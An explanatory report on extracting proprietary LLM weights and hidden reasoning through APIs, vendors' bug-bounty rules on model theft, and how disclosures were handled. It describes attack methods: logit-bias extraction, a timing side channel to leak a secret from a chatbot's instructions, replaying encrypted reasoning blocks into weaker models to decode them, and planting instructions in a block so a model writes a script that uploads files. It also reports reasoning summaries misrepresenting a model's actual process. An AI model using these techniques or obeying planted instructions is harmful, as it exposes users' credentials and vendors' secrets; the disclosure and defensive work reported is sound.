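Some research tries to narrow down G. Most language models rescale each hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, whose shape contains information about G. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered the ellipse of a model with 1 million weights and a width of 64. For larger models, they estimated a cost of $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. For a 70-billion-weight model as wide as Heron, an attacker would need about 34 million outputs, costing over $16 million. By extrapolation,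 which they describe as only a rough guide, fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years on the researchers' 64 processors.

According to Carlini and colleagues, even an attacker who did everything mathematically possible would still be missing about half of G's h² numbers. For Heron, the $16 million would buy about 34 million numbers, less than 0.05% of the model, at roughly 50 cents each. There could be a cheaper way, because vendors often round weights to 4 or 8 bits, and very few choices of G would turn the recovered matrix into one containing only values the rounding allows. Finding the right G is a type of problem believed to be intractable in general, although particular cases may be easier.

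Another approach uses token rankings instead of probabilities. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) replace each logit with the token's rank, where the most likely token ranks first, and then apply the same decomposition as before. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, they recovered the width and an approximate version of the last layer from the full rankings.

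This weakens a defence suggested by Carlini's group, in which vendors replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer who can ban tokens can ask for the most likely one, ban it, and repeat until they have the full ranking. For Heron, that would take about 100,000 requests per prompt. Limiting the length of the list would cut the process short, and seems to be an effective defence. When Finlayson and colleagues used only the top-ranked tokens of Pythia-70M, they needed about 16,000 of its 50,304 before their estimate was closer to the model's true last layer than the last layer of a sibling model trained on similar data. APIs that return logprobs typically show 20 tokens or fewer.

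*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover the constant shared by all the logits for a prompt, which softmax is supposed to hide. The method relies on rounding in the FP32 format, where the values just above 32 are twice as far apart as those just below it. Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28, or 29.875 and 27.875, which give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's, so that before rounding the second should win by about 0.0000014. If the logits started at 30 and 28, both sums round to 32, and the first token wins if the software breaks ties in its favour. If they started at 29.875 and 27.875, the sums fall just below 32, where the spacing is fine enough to keep them different, and the second token wins. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart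 from the chosen token alone.

The attack worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models, using about 118 requests per input on average. Chen and Gong also extracted the full last layer, apart from G, of a tiny model with 260,000 weights. That layer has 32,768 entries (512 × 64), and extracting it took about 1.4 million token choices. They used about 98% of those choices to measure gaps between logits, as in the 2024 attack. The new technique supplied only 64 of the entries, a row that attacks based on gaps can't recover.

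The experiments ran on the researchers' own machines under fixed settings, not on a commercial API, where conditions would be harder. Just changing how many requests the computer processed together shifted the logits slightly. Random tie-breaking did not stop the attack, but it increased the number of responses needed. In simulations, an adapted version recovered 2,516 of 2,520 pairs of logits, using an average of 632 responses per pair instead of at most 50. A vendor can close the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which left ordinary outputs unchanged in the researchers' tests.

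An attacker may be able to exploit this structure without recovering any weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, find that mixtures like those in the toy table also hold approximately across whole responses. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops the theory of learning a model this way. Someone who did this to Heron would have an imitation of its behaviour, so the method is closer to distillation than to parameter extraction.

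### What APIs still return

Some APIs still return logprobs, though fewer than in 2023. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked OpenRouter, which offers more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. These included all the available xAI models and several from OpenAI, including the GPT-4.1 series. Many of the others were open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal because anyone can download the weights.

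Finlayson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs, and only for a handful of models. This seems to conflict with the finding about xAI, unless xAI doesn't count as major. Access is shrinking, though exactly which providers still offer it is less clear. According to *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, a blog post by researchers who retested their earlier work on newer models, most of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models return no logprobs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them only when the customer turns reasoning off.

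The logprobs that remain are also less useful to an attacker. According to Finlayson and colleagues, after the 2024 disclosures OpenAI began returning logprobs without the bias applied, so boosting a token no longer reveals its logprob. An attacker can still use binary search on any API that accepts a logit bias. The team estimated that collecting enough outputs this way from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $16,384, compared with $512 when the API returned logprobs with the bias applied. They knew of no method that would work on an API without logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the 2024 attack did not work on its models.

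## What do AI vendors' bounty rules say about stealing a model?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all accept some reports about stolen or leaking models, but their criteria differ. Google has required exact or complete extraction, while Microsoft requires the extraction to be sufficiently accurate. OpenAI lists hidden reasoning as a separate category and covers weights only under a general clause about proprietary information. None of the three mentions distillation. All three have changed their rules since 2023, so it matters which version a researcher reads.

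### Google's criteria of October 2023

On 26 October 2023, Google (2023) published a table of the AI flaws it would and would not reward. One category was "Model Theft / Exfiltration", which Google described as attacks that steal details about a model, such as its architecture or weights. An attack was in scope if it extracted the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential or proprietary model, and out of scope if the extraction was imprecise or the model wasn't confidential.

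Weights that a researcher computed from the answers of Google's Gemma models would not meet the confidentiality condition, because Google already publishes those weights. Google set similar conditions elsewhere in the table. It accepted reports of extracted training data only if the data was sensitive and not public, and reports of an extracted system prompt (the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's text) only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

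The exactness condition is harder, because Google did not define "exact". If the word is taken literally, only someone who copied the files could meet the condition for weights, since Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can get a standard transformer's exact weights by queries alone. Google probably meant something looser, because its criteria were supposed to cover attacks specific to AI, but a researcher couldn't be sure from the text.

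Architecture is different, because queries can establish whether Heron's width is exactly 8,192. It is unclear whether that one fact counts as the "exact architecture" or whether the researcher needs the whole design.

The two halves of the rule can also conflict. Google accepted attacks that extract the exact architecture *or* weights, and rejected attacks in which the architecture *and* weights "are not extracted precisely". A researcher who extracted the exact width and a rough version of the last layer could argue that she meets the first half. A strict reader could reply that she fails the second, because she did not extract both precisely.

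Google placed these criteria in its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, which suits attacks made through queries. Google distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need fixing, from abuse risks, which often come with features it wants to keep. One of its examples of an abuse risk is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Importing one address book is harmless, but if the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a large database of users. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models likewise abused two legitimate features, logprobs and logit bias, by combining them over many requests.

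The reward grid suits model theft less well. Google judged impact by the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and by how many users were at risk. Extracting a model's weights mainly harms Google and may leave users' accounts and data safe. Google judged probability by what an attacker would need beforehand and by how likely the victim was to notice. A report that scored high on both impact and probability could earn up to $13,337, while one that scored medium on both earned $1,337. The panel could pay more for an unusually clever or severe finding, which might have raised the reward for an elegant extraction attack.

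These criteria lasted about two years. The March 2025 version of the abuse programme's rules still had the same wording on model theft.

### Google's AI programme of October 2025

On 6 October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the program covers flaws in which interacting with a language model or another generative AI system is an integral part. That definition includes computing a model's weights from its answers, but not downloading them from an open storage bucket, which doesn't require prompting the model.

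Google seems to have narrowed the wording on theft at the same time. A press summary, *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, describes the category as security problems that could let attackers steal "complete, confidential model parameters", and gives exposed Google APIs as an example. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* mentions the exfiltration of model parameters but not architecture. If these paraphrases are accurate, Google has replaced "exact" with "complete" and no longer lists architecture details.

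The two words set different tests. A researcher who recovered Heron's last layer to the last digit would have exact weights, but only a little over 1% of the complete set. The newer wording may be more generous in another respect, because "could" suggests that the researcher has to show that a flaw makes the theft possible but need not carry it out.

Google's AI programme pays relatively little for model theft. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) lists it with phishing enablement among the "smaller issues", which earn up to $5,000. "Rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data, earn up to $20,000, and leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000. Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000. If the same bonus applied to model theft, its maximum would be $7,500. Under the abuse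 programme's grid, a model theft report could in principle have earned $13,337, so Google lowered the maximum for model theft while raising the top reward for AI flaws overall.

A researcher could easily spend more than $5,000 on the attack. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layer of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $8,000 in API fees. A researcher who spent that much attacking a Google model would lose money even with the maximum basic reward, and the last layer alone might not count as complete parameters.

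Rewards in the programme also depend on the product. SecurityWeek lists three tiers: flagship products, which include Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail; standard products, such as the developer tool AI Studio; and everything else. This makes sense for attacks on users, since a flaw in Gmail would harm far more people than one in AI Studio. The tiers suit model theft less well, because the same model can run behind several products and its weights are worth the same to a thief whichever product leaked them.

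A finding that is also a conventional security flaw can earn much more. According to SecurityWeek, a single panel now reviews all reports and pays the highest reward available in either the abuse or the security table. Google's long-standing general programme also remains open, and an early 2025 version of its rules covered almost everything on google.com, youtube.com and deepmind.com, the site of Google's AI laboratory. Unit 42's 2026 report on Vertex AI described a conventional flaw, in which a guessable bucket name led to other customers' weights.

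TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) describes how a researcher known as Brutecat used AI to test more than 1,500 Google APIs for flaws that let one user reach another user's data. He says he earned over $500,000 in under three months, though Google has not confirmed the total. The individual rewards described in public ranged from $12,000 to $30,000, and even the lowest is more than twice the basic maximum for model theft. A researcher who reached some weights through a broken access check would therefore do well to describe the access check first.

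Google excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because it doesn't consider a bounty the right way to deal with content problems. It asks users to report them through each product's feedback tools. If someone reports that they persuaded a Gemini model to write out its hidden reasoning, Google could plausibly treat that as a jailbreak too, because the 2023 criteria have no category for reasoning traces and press accounts of the 2025 programme don't mention one.

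### What the AI programme paid in 2025

Press reports differ on how much Google's AI bug bounty programme paid in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the AI programme and $890,000 for AI flaws across all of Google's programmes, as does TechRepublic. Heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $390,000 for the AI programme and the same $890,000 across all programmes. SecurityWeek attributes the entire $890,000 to the AI programme.

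The lower figures are more plausible. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. The event took place in April, six months before the AI programme opened, so its rewards probably account for much of the difference between the two totals.

None of these accounts gives a figure for model theft, so researchers may have earned nothing for reporting it in 2025. Google has set a low reward for it. Reports at the Tokyo event earned roughly $5,700 on average, more than the basic maximum that the AI programme later set for stealing a model.

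### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft addressed model stealing two months before Google. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an addition to the company's "bug bar", the scale its engineers and outside researchers use to judge how serious a flaw is. One new category, "inferential information disclosure", covers information that an attacker works out from a model's behaviour. One of several types in that category was model stealing, which Microsoft defined as inferring a model's architecture or weights by interacting with it.

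Microsoft explicitly distinguishes parameter extraction from weight exfiltration. If someone takes the weights from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft treats the flaw as ordinary information disclosure, which its rules covered long before it wrote any about AI.

In its current, undated classification, Microsoft calls the inferential kind "Model Theft" and rates it by how secret the model is. The rating is Critical, the highest on the scale, if Microsoft classes the architecture or weights as confidential or highly confidential. It is Important for information Microsoft classes as "general" and Low for public information, whereas Google would have rejected a report about a public model.

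Stealing a secret model is the only inferential disclosure that Microsoft rates Critical. It rates reconstructing confidential training records and extracting another user's confidential input as Important. Outside that category, it gives a Critical rating to prompt injections that steal another user's data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft therefore rates stealing a secret model as severely as some of the worst attacks on users, while Google pays four times as much for the worst attacks on users as for model theft.

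Microsoft's category applies only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". This doesn't require exact recovery, but Microsoft gives no number, so a researcher who recovered weights to within 1% of their true values on average could not tell from the text whether that was enough.

Microsoft's example of model theft is an attacker who makes a "functionally equivalent copy" of a model using only its responses. Jagielski and colleagues, whom Microsoft cites, use that term for a copy that gives the same output as the original for every possible input. This is a more sensible test for a query attack than requiring an exact copy, because it compares only outputs, which are all an attacker can observe through queries.

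The example doesn't match Microsoft's definition of model theft, which is inferring or extracting the architecture or weights. Someone could in principle build a functionally equivalent copy with a different architecture and different weights. Microsoft doesn't explain whether the definition or the example applies when they conflict.

Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability in 2023, but now states that it isn't one. Its current classification has no entry for reasoning traces.

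Microsoft's engineers triage reports using the severity classification and how easy a flaw is to exploit. The classification contains no reward amounts, so a researcher with a Critical finding would still have to look for a Microsoft bounty that pays for it.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI divides the subject between two programmes. On 25 March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for issues that create real risks of abuse or harm but may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One of its three categories, "OpenAI Proprietary Information", covers model outputs that "return proprietary information related to reasoning" and vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information.

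Neither Google's 2023 criteria nor Microsoft's classification has anything like OpenAI's rule about reasoning. OpenAI doesn't require a complete trace or the exact wording, and it doesn't set a success rate. It does set one for prompt injections that hijack someone else's AI agent, which have to work at least half the time.

The same programme excludes jailbreaks, yet many people would call it a jailbreak to coax a model into printing its hidden reasoning, because OpenAI trained or instructed the model not to do so. The specific category for hidden reasoning presumably takes priority over the general exclusion, since OpenAI would otherwise have had little reason to list that category.

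The second part is much vaguer. OpenAI doesn't list what it considers proprietary, but weights surely qualify, and architecture details probably do too. OpenAI asked Carlini's group to keep the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo secret, so it evidently thought even that one number worth protecting. The rule doesn't require the information to be exact or complete. On paper, this makes it the broadest of the three for partial extractions, but researchers also have the least idea of what to expect from it.

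OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that much, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and include clear steps for dealing with it. OpenAI has the final say on whether to pay and how much.

The older Security Bug Bounty pays far more. OpenAI directs researchers there if a flaw lets users reach features, data or functions beyond their permissions. A flaw that gave an intruder access to the weight files would normally qualify. OpenAI raised the programme's rewards in early November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API platform can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can earn up to $100,000,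 or $172,000 with bonuses for the quality of the report and the researcher's record with the programme.

Pogorelec mentions no separate reward for weights. OpenAI would presumably judge a flaw that exposed them by its severity, as it does other access flaws. It would probably rate open access to its best model's weights as critical, but that is a guess. Pogorelec's article also leaves out the safety programme, so the $7,500 maximum dates from March, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

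What OpenAI pays for a secret can therefore depend on how the researcher got it. If she learns a model's width by breaking into an internal server, she has gone beyond her permissions, and the Security Bug Bounty applies. If she computes the same number from API answers, it is less clear which programme applies. She used only features that her account allows, which points to the safety programme, but she also obtained data that OpenAI never meant customers to have, which could point to the security programme.

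OpenAI's teams may move a report from one programme to the other, so submitting to the wrong one shouldn't get it rejected. The choice could still greatly affect the reward, since the ordinary maximum for a critical security flaw is four times the maximum in the safety programme. A report that reveals only a model's width would probably earn much less than the maximum in either programme.

### Mozilla's 0DIN

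0DIN, Mozilla's generative AI bounty, has the broadest definition. Its "Weights and Layers Disclosure" class covers learned parameters and architectural details that an attacker obtains by "extracting or deducing" them. The class therefore includes both files copied from a server and parameters computed from a model's answers. Google and Microsoft treat the two separately.

The undated entry sets no threshold for accuracy or completeness. It also doesn't explicitly require the model to be secret, although the harms it lists, such as lost competitive advantage and revealed techniques, would hardly arise with a public one. 0DIN rates the class "Severe" and lists no price for it.

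0DIN's only example is a theft of weights through the serving systems, which Google and Microsoft would both treat as a conventional security flaw. The example is therefore little help to someone who has deduced one layer of a model through an API, though 0DIN's definition seems to cover that case.

### The rules side by side

| Programme and date | What it covers | How exact? | Must the model be confidential? | Severity or reward | Where reports go |
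|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, criteria of October 2023, replaced in October 2025 | Architecture or weights | "Exact" | Yes | Up to $13,337 | Abuse programme |
| Google, AI programme of October 2025, as the press describes it | Model parameters | "Complete" | Yes | Up to $5,000 before bonuses | AI programme; conventional flaws also fit the general programme |
| Microsoft, first version August 2023, current version undated | Architecture or weights inferred through the model | "Sufficient" accuracy | No, but the rating depends on it | Critical if confidential, Important if general, Low if public; no amount given | Microsoft Security Response Center |
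| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Reasoning and other proprietary information | No threshold | The information must be proprietary | Up to $7,500 | Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty, rewards of November 2026 | Access beyond a user's permissions | No threshold for models | No such condition | Critical flaws up to $30,000, exceptional ones up to $100,000, bonuses extra | Bugcrowd |
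| 0DIN, undated | Parameters and architecture details, extracted or deduced | No threshold | Not stated | Severe; no amount given | 0DIN |

The table leaves out Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, so it is no guide to what those companies accept or pay.

A hypothetical finding shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a researcher uses only API answers to rebuild all of Heron, and her copy gives the same output as the original for every prompt. Nobody can do this to a model of Heron's size, but it is the most a query attack could achieve. Her copy's weights would still differ from those in the vendor's files.

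If Heron were a confidential Microsoft model, her finding would match the company's example and earn a Critical rating. Under Google's 2023 criteria, a strict panel could reject her weights as inexact, though she might still qualify if she had the exact architecture. The word "complete" in Google's 2025 programme fits her finding better, since she has a value for every parameter, but Google could object that they aren't Heron's parameters. OpenAI would have to decide whether a set of numbers that appears nowhere in its files is its proprietary information. A sensible panel would surely pay her in all these cases, but it would have to read the rules loosely, and it might not do that for a less spectacular finding.

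The conditions also differ in what the researcher must prove. She can show that a copy behaves like the original by sending both the same prompts and comparing the answers. If a rule requires the weights to be exact, she needs the vendor's engineers to check them, because only the vendor has the true weights. In the 2024 work, OpenAI had to confirm the widths.

### Where distillation fits

None of the texts in the table uses the word "distillation", but Google's 2023 criteria exclude it. The makers of Wren, the student model trained on Heron's answers, copied Heron's abilities without extracting its architecture or weights, so a report on their method would not meet the requirement for precise extraction. The 2025 wording about complete parameters would also exclude it.

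Microsoft's example comes closer to including distillation, since a student trained only on a model's answers is a copy made from its responses. But the example requires functional equivalence, so Wren wouldn't qualify because it comes close to Heron only on contract law. A student that matched Heron on every prompt would qualify, though it may not be possible to train one.

A student that gave the same answer as Heron to 98% of prompts would be a harder case, because Microsoft requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether an attacker has to be accurate about the weights or about the answers. The category's definition suggests the weights, since it is about inferring facts such as architecture and weights, but the example suggests the answers.

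0DIN also mentions replicating a model's capabilities and cloning its performance, but as things an attacker can do after obtaining the model's internals. Its entry therefore doesn't cover someone who trains a student model without them.

A researcher might also argue from the contact-import example in Google's abuse rules that if unlimited contact lookups are an abuse risk, so is an API that lets one customer collect millions of answers. Google did invite reports of AI flaws outside its list, provided that they met the programme's general conditions. But the list already covered model theft and excluded imprecise copies, so a panel could accept the comparison with contacts and still reject the report.

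OpenAI comes closest to covering distillation, though its rules don't name it. Its Safety Bug Bounty rewards reports of ways to bypass anti-automation controls, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evade restrictions, suspensions and bans. These controls hinder distillation, because someone who wants half a million answers will usually automate the requests and will want a new account if OpenAI closes theirs.

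Suppose Heron's vendor had the same rule and had banned Wren's makers, who then found they could open a new account with a clean record by adding a full stop to their old email address. A researcher who noticed this could report it and expect the vendor to fix the sign-up check. Her report would be just as valid if spammers were using the trick, because the flaw is in how the vendor enforces its bans.

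If she knew only that Wren's makers were distilling Heron, she would have much less to report, because she would be accusing a customer without identifying a faulty control. Google draws the same distinction for fake reviews on Google Maps. A technique for posting them in bulk without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report that a particular business has fake reviews does not.

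## What happened when researchers reported extraction flaws?

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after researchers showed them the last-layer attack, although nobody could identify a practical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic were less receptive in May 2026, when a cryptographer told them that customers could reuse encrypted blocks of hidden reasoning in other people's conversations. That flaw remained unfixed until another team used it to read the reasoning.

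### The last-layer attack, from idea to repair

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023, they realised that it would work on the APIs behind commercial models such as ChatGPT. They had a working version in November, and in December they notified every vendor they knew was vulnerable. They also notified several popular services not vulnerable to this attack, in case a variant worked on them.

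The group waited 90 days before publishing, which is standard in security research. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out the same month.

A researcher who thinks that an API leaks weights has to extract some to be sure, whereas one who finds an open storage bucket can just send the vendor a link. Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before attacking five of its models, which they chose because they could not get permission for any other production models. The attack also applied to Google's PaLM-2. Eight of the paper's 13 authors gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and another worked at OpenAI. Few outside researchers have colleagues at both companies, so this case may have gone more smoothly than most would.

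OpenAI confirmed the results, and the researchers then deleted everything they had collected. They had not extracted the last layers of three of the five models, "to preserve security of the weights". (According to one sentence in the paper, the full attack worked on all five, but the notes to its results contradict this.) The researchers published the widths of the three models that OpenAI had retired by then and agreed to withhold the widths of the other two.

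OpenAI and Google both limited customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs in the same request. The attack is about ten times cheaper for someone who can use both, so the change made it more expensive but did not prevent it. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning logprobs for the tokens in a customer's prompt.

The alternatives had larger drawbacks. Removing logit bias would have broken the software of customers who need it, for example to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers. Adding random noise to the logits would have stopped the attack but could have made the models less useful. Capping biased requests per prompt would have forced vendors to track requests across all customers, since an attacker can open several accounts. A vendor could also disguise a model's width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide by adding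 dimensions that barely affect its answers.

The flaw remained in OpenAI's API for about three months after the group reported it, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta also found it in that time. They collected their outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI changed the API. Carlini and colleagues cite this parallel discovery as a reason to publish, arguing that criminals could find such a simple attack too.

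Neither the paper nor the group's blog post mentions a bounty. Google had published its criteria for model theft in October 2023, just before the group built its attack, but companies rarely pay bounties to their own staff. OpenAI's bounty for leaks of proprietary information opened two years after the paper came out.

### Why customers receive reasoning they can't read

Suppose Heron has found the flaw in a customer's contract, and the customer then asks it to rewrite the faulty clause. Heron would do this better with its earlier reasoning available, but the vendor's servers may not have kept it. Many APIs are stateless, so the servers store nothing between requests and the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time.

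Vendors encrypt the reasoning so that the customer's software can store it along with everything else without the customer being able to read it. The software returns the encrypted block with the next request, and the vendor's servers decrypt it and pass the text to the model. The vendor doesn't have to store the reasoning, which also suits customers who don't want the vendor to keep their data.

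Each block carries an authentication code, which the servers use to check that nobody has altered the contents. If a customer changes one character of the encrypted text, the servers reject the block. But the code didn't tie the block to a particular conversation, so a customer could move an intact block from one conversation to another and the servers would still accept it.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, distinguish three versions of this problem. A customer may be able to reuse a block in another of their own conversations, in a conversation on someone else's account, or with a different model from the same vendor. Some of this flexibility is useful, because a customer who switches from an expensive model to a cheap one halfway through a job will want to keep the reasoning so far. But it also lets the cheap model read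 the expensive one's reasoning.

### Green's two bounty reports

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, came across the blocks when he got an error message about a signature on Claude's "thinking" while setting up an AI agent. He spent a weekend investigating and published the results on 29 May 2026 in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*.

He couldn't read or alter the blocks, but he could replay them. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted old blocks in new sessions, even on different accounts, which suggested that each company encrypted all users' reasoning with a single key. OpenAI also accepted one model's blocks in sessions with another, while the Claude models were more restrictive.

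A server might decrypt a block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the models were reading the replayed text. In one test, a GPT model reasoned about a social security number. When Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, the model output the number without being asked. He couldn't turn this into a reliable way to steal secrets, though. If he told the model in the original session not to reveal something, it mostly stayed hidden after the replay.

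Green also found a side channel, a way to learn a secret from something incidental such as timing. Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on Heron and puts a discount code in its instructions, with an order never to reveal it. A user asks it to do an easy calculation if the first binary digit of the code is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and to give the same short reply either way. The reply doesn't reveal the digit, but a long calculation produces a bigger block, a higher token count and a longer wait. Green tested this on an eight-digit binary secret, with ten trials per digit, and could tell the ones from the zeros.

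He hoped to extract the vendors' own hidden instructions in the same way. The GPT and Claude models had none when used through the API, though they readily generated fake ones.

Green reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounties. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce his results, and he then sent his scripts, but too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays or side channels, although it said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called this "a fine decision", except that it relies on developers to be careful. He still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before somebody found a use for this.

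Anthropic's answer was reasonable given its evidence, since Green said he couldn't show what harm would follow. The flaw was still real. Unit 42's 2026 report on Vertex AI also concerned a missing ownership check, and Google gave it top severity within five days. But Unit 42 could show Google a model and credentials from other deployments, while Green had only replayed blocks from his own sessions.

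### How a weaker model exposed the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues built on Green's work and tested the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026. Vendors train their best models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but often put less effort into training their cheaper models to do so. The team attached an encrypted block from a strong model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, to a request to a weaker one, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's servers decrypted the block for Haiku, and the researchers prompted Haiku to reproduce its contents. Opus never received a suspicious request, so a vendor monitoring only its best model for signs of extraction would have missed the attack.

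Almost any Claude model would accept another's blocks, except that Fable 5's blocks worked only with Fable 5. Google's Gemini models all accepted one another's blocks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier generations. In May, Green had found it harder to use one Claude model's blocks with another, perhaps because he tried different combinations or because Anthropic had changed something since.

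Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and compared the length of the recovered reasoning with the number of reasoning tokens the API charged for. They couldn't compare the text itself because only the vendor has the original. They report a median ratio of recovered to billed length of 1.00 for all three vendors, with 82% to 89% of traces within 5% of their original length. The recovered text was also about five times as long as the summaries that customers normally see.

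A weak model that was summarising or making things up would be unlikely to produce text of the right length so consistently. But a matching length doesn't prove that the words match, and the researchers acknowledge they couldn't verify every token.

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku, enough to train a student model, would cost only about $720, or 7 cents each, assuming 12,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per trace. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the traces and allows only one attempt at each. OpenAI's weakest suitable model was more resistant than Haiku and often required several attempts, so its traces would presumably have cost more.

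### Passwords in published logs

An attacker didn't have to generate the traces, because developers had already published many of them. Developers share logs from their AI agents, often so that others can check their results, and these logs contain the encrypted blocks. Careful developers remove passwords from the visible text before publishing, but they can't see what is in the encrypted blocks.

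Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model they used to look for private information found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Sessions from genuine users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Other items came from benchmark tests, where the personal details often belonged to an invented person.

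Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block. Requests to clean up a project were a common cause. If a developer asks an agent to remove all the passwords before publication, the agent may list them in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to delete. The developer then publishes the cleaned project along with a log that contains the list.

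Of the 704 private items from genuine users in the encrypted blocks, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could have read them without an attack. The other 64 were only in the blocks. They are the best evidence of new harm, because the people who published them may have believed they had removed them or may never have seen them.

The researchers also showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a block. They got a small OpenAI model to reason about a rule requiring it to send copies of presentations to an outside server, then put the resulting block into a conversation with a stronger model. When they asked that model for a script to edit a presentation, it wrote one that also uploaded the file. A user who resumed a shared session containing such a block would see nothing wrong in the visible text.

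Panfilov and colleagues also found, incidentally, that the summaries vendors show in place of the reasoning were sometimes misleading. On one competition mathematics problem, the summary showed Claude Opus 4.8 working towards a solution step by step, but in the decoded trace the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer. The researchers are unsure whether vendors should encrypt reasoning. Encryption can keep users from seeing dangerous information that appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, though it also prevents them from checking what the model did with their data.

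### The repairs

The team reported the flaws to the three vendors, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing in August 2026. All three vendors acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. Neither the paper nor the team's online summary mentions a bounty. The researchers spent about $30,000 on API credits for the whole project, four times the maximum reward OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty offered in March.

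Panfilov and colleagues propose two main repairs. One is for the vendor to keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number. The customer then has no block to replay, but the vendor has to store a lot of text, run a more complicated service, and keep data that some customers have asked it not to keep.

Alternatively, the vendor can keep sending blocks but tie each one to its original context. The servers would include the account, the conversation and the preceding messages when they compute the authentication code. If somebody moved Heron's reasoning about the contract into another conversation, the code would no longer match and the servers would reject the block. This needs no extra storage, but it can invalidate legitimate blocks when a customer edits an earlier message, shortens a long conversation or changes models.

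Vendors seem to have mostly responded by restricting where the blocks can be used. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the typical fix makes a block valid only in its original conversation and for the model that produced it. OpenAI later described a similar rule. O'Shei reports that if a customer edits an earlier message, the API now drops the reasoning that came after it.

### Why the later report got a different response

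Panfilov's group and Green each reported the same design flaw, a few weeks apart. Green showed that the servers accepted blocks they should have refused. Panfilov's group could recover whole traces and had found real people's passwords. The group takes the vendors' quick response as proof that the problem was critical, and says that vendors at first saw no security implications in Green's report. Green says that only Anthropic told him this, and that OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his results.

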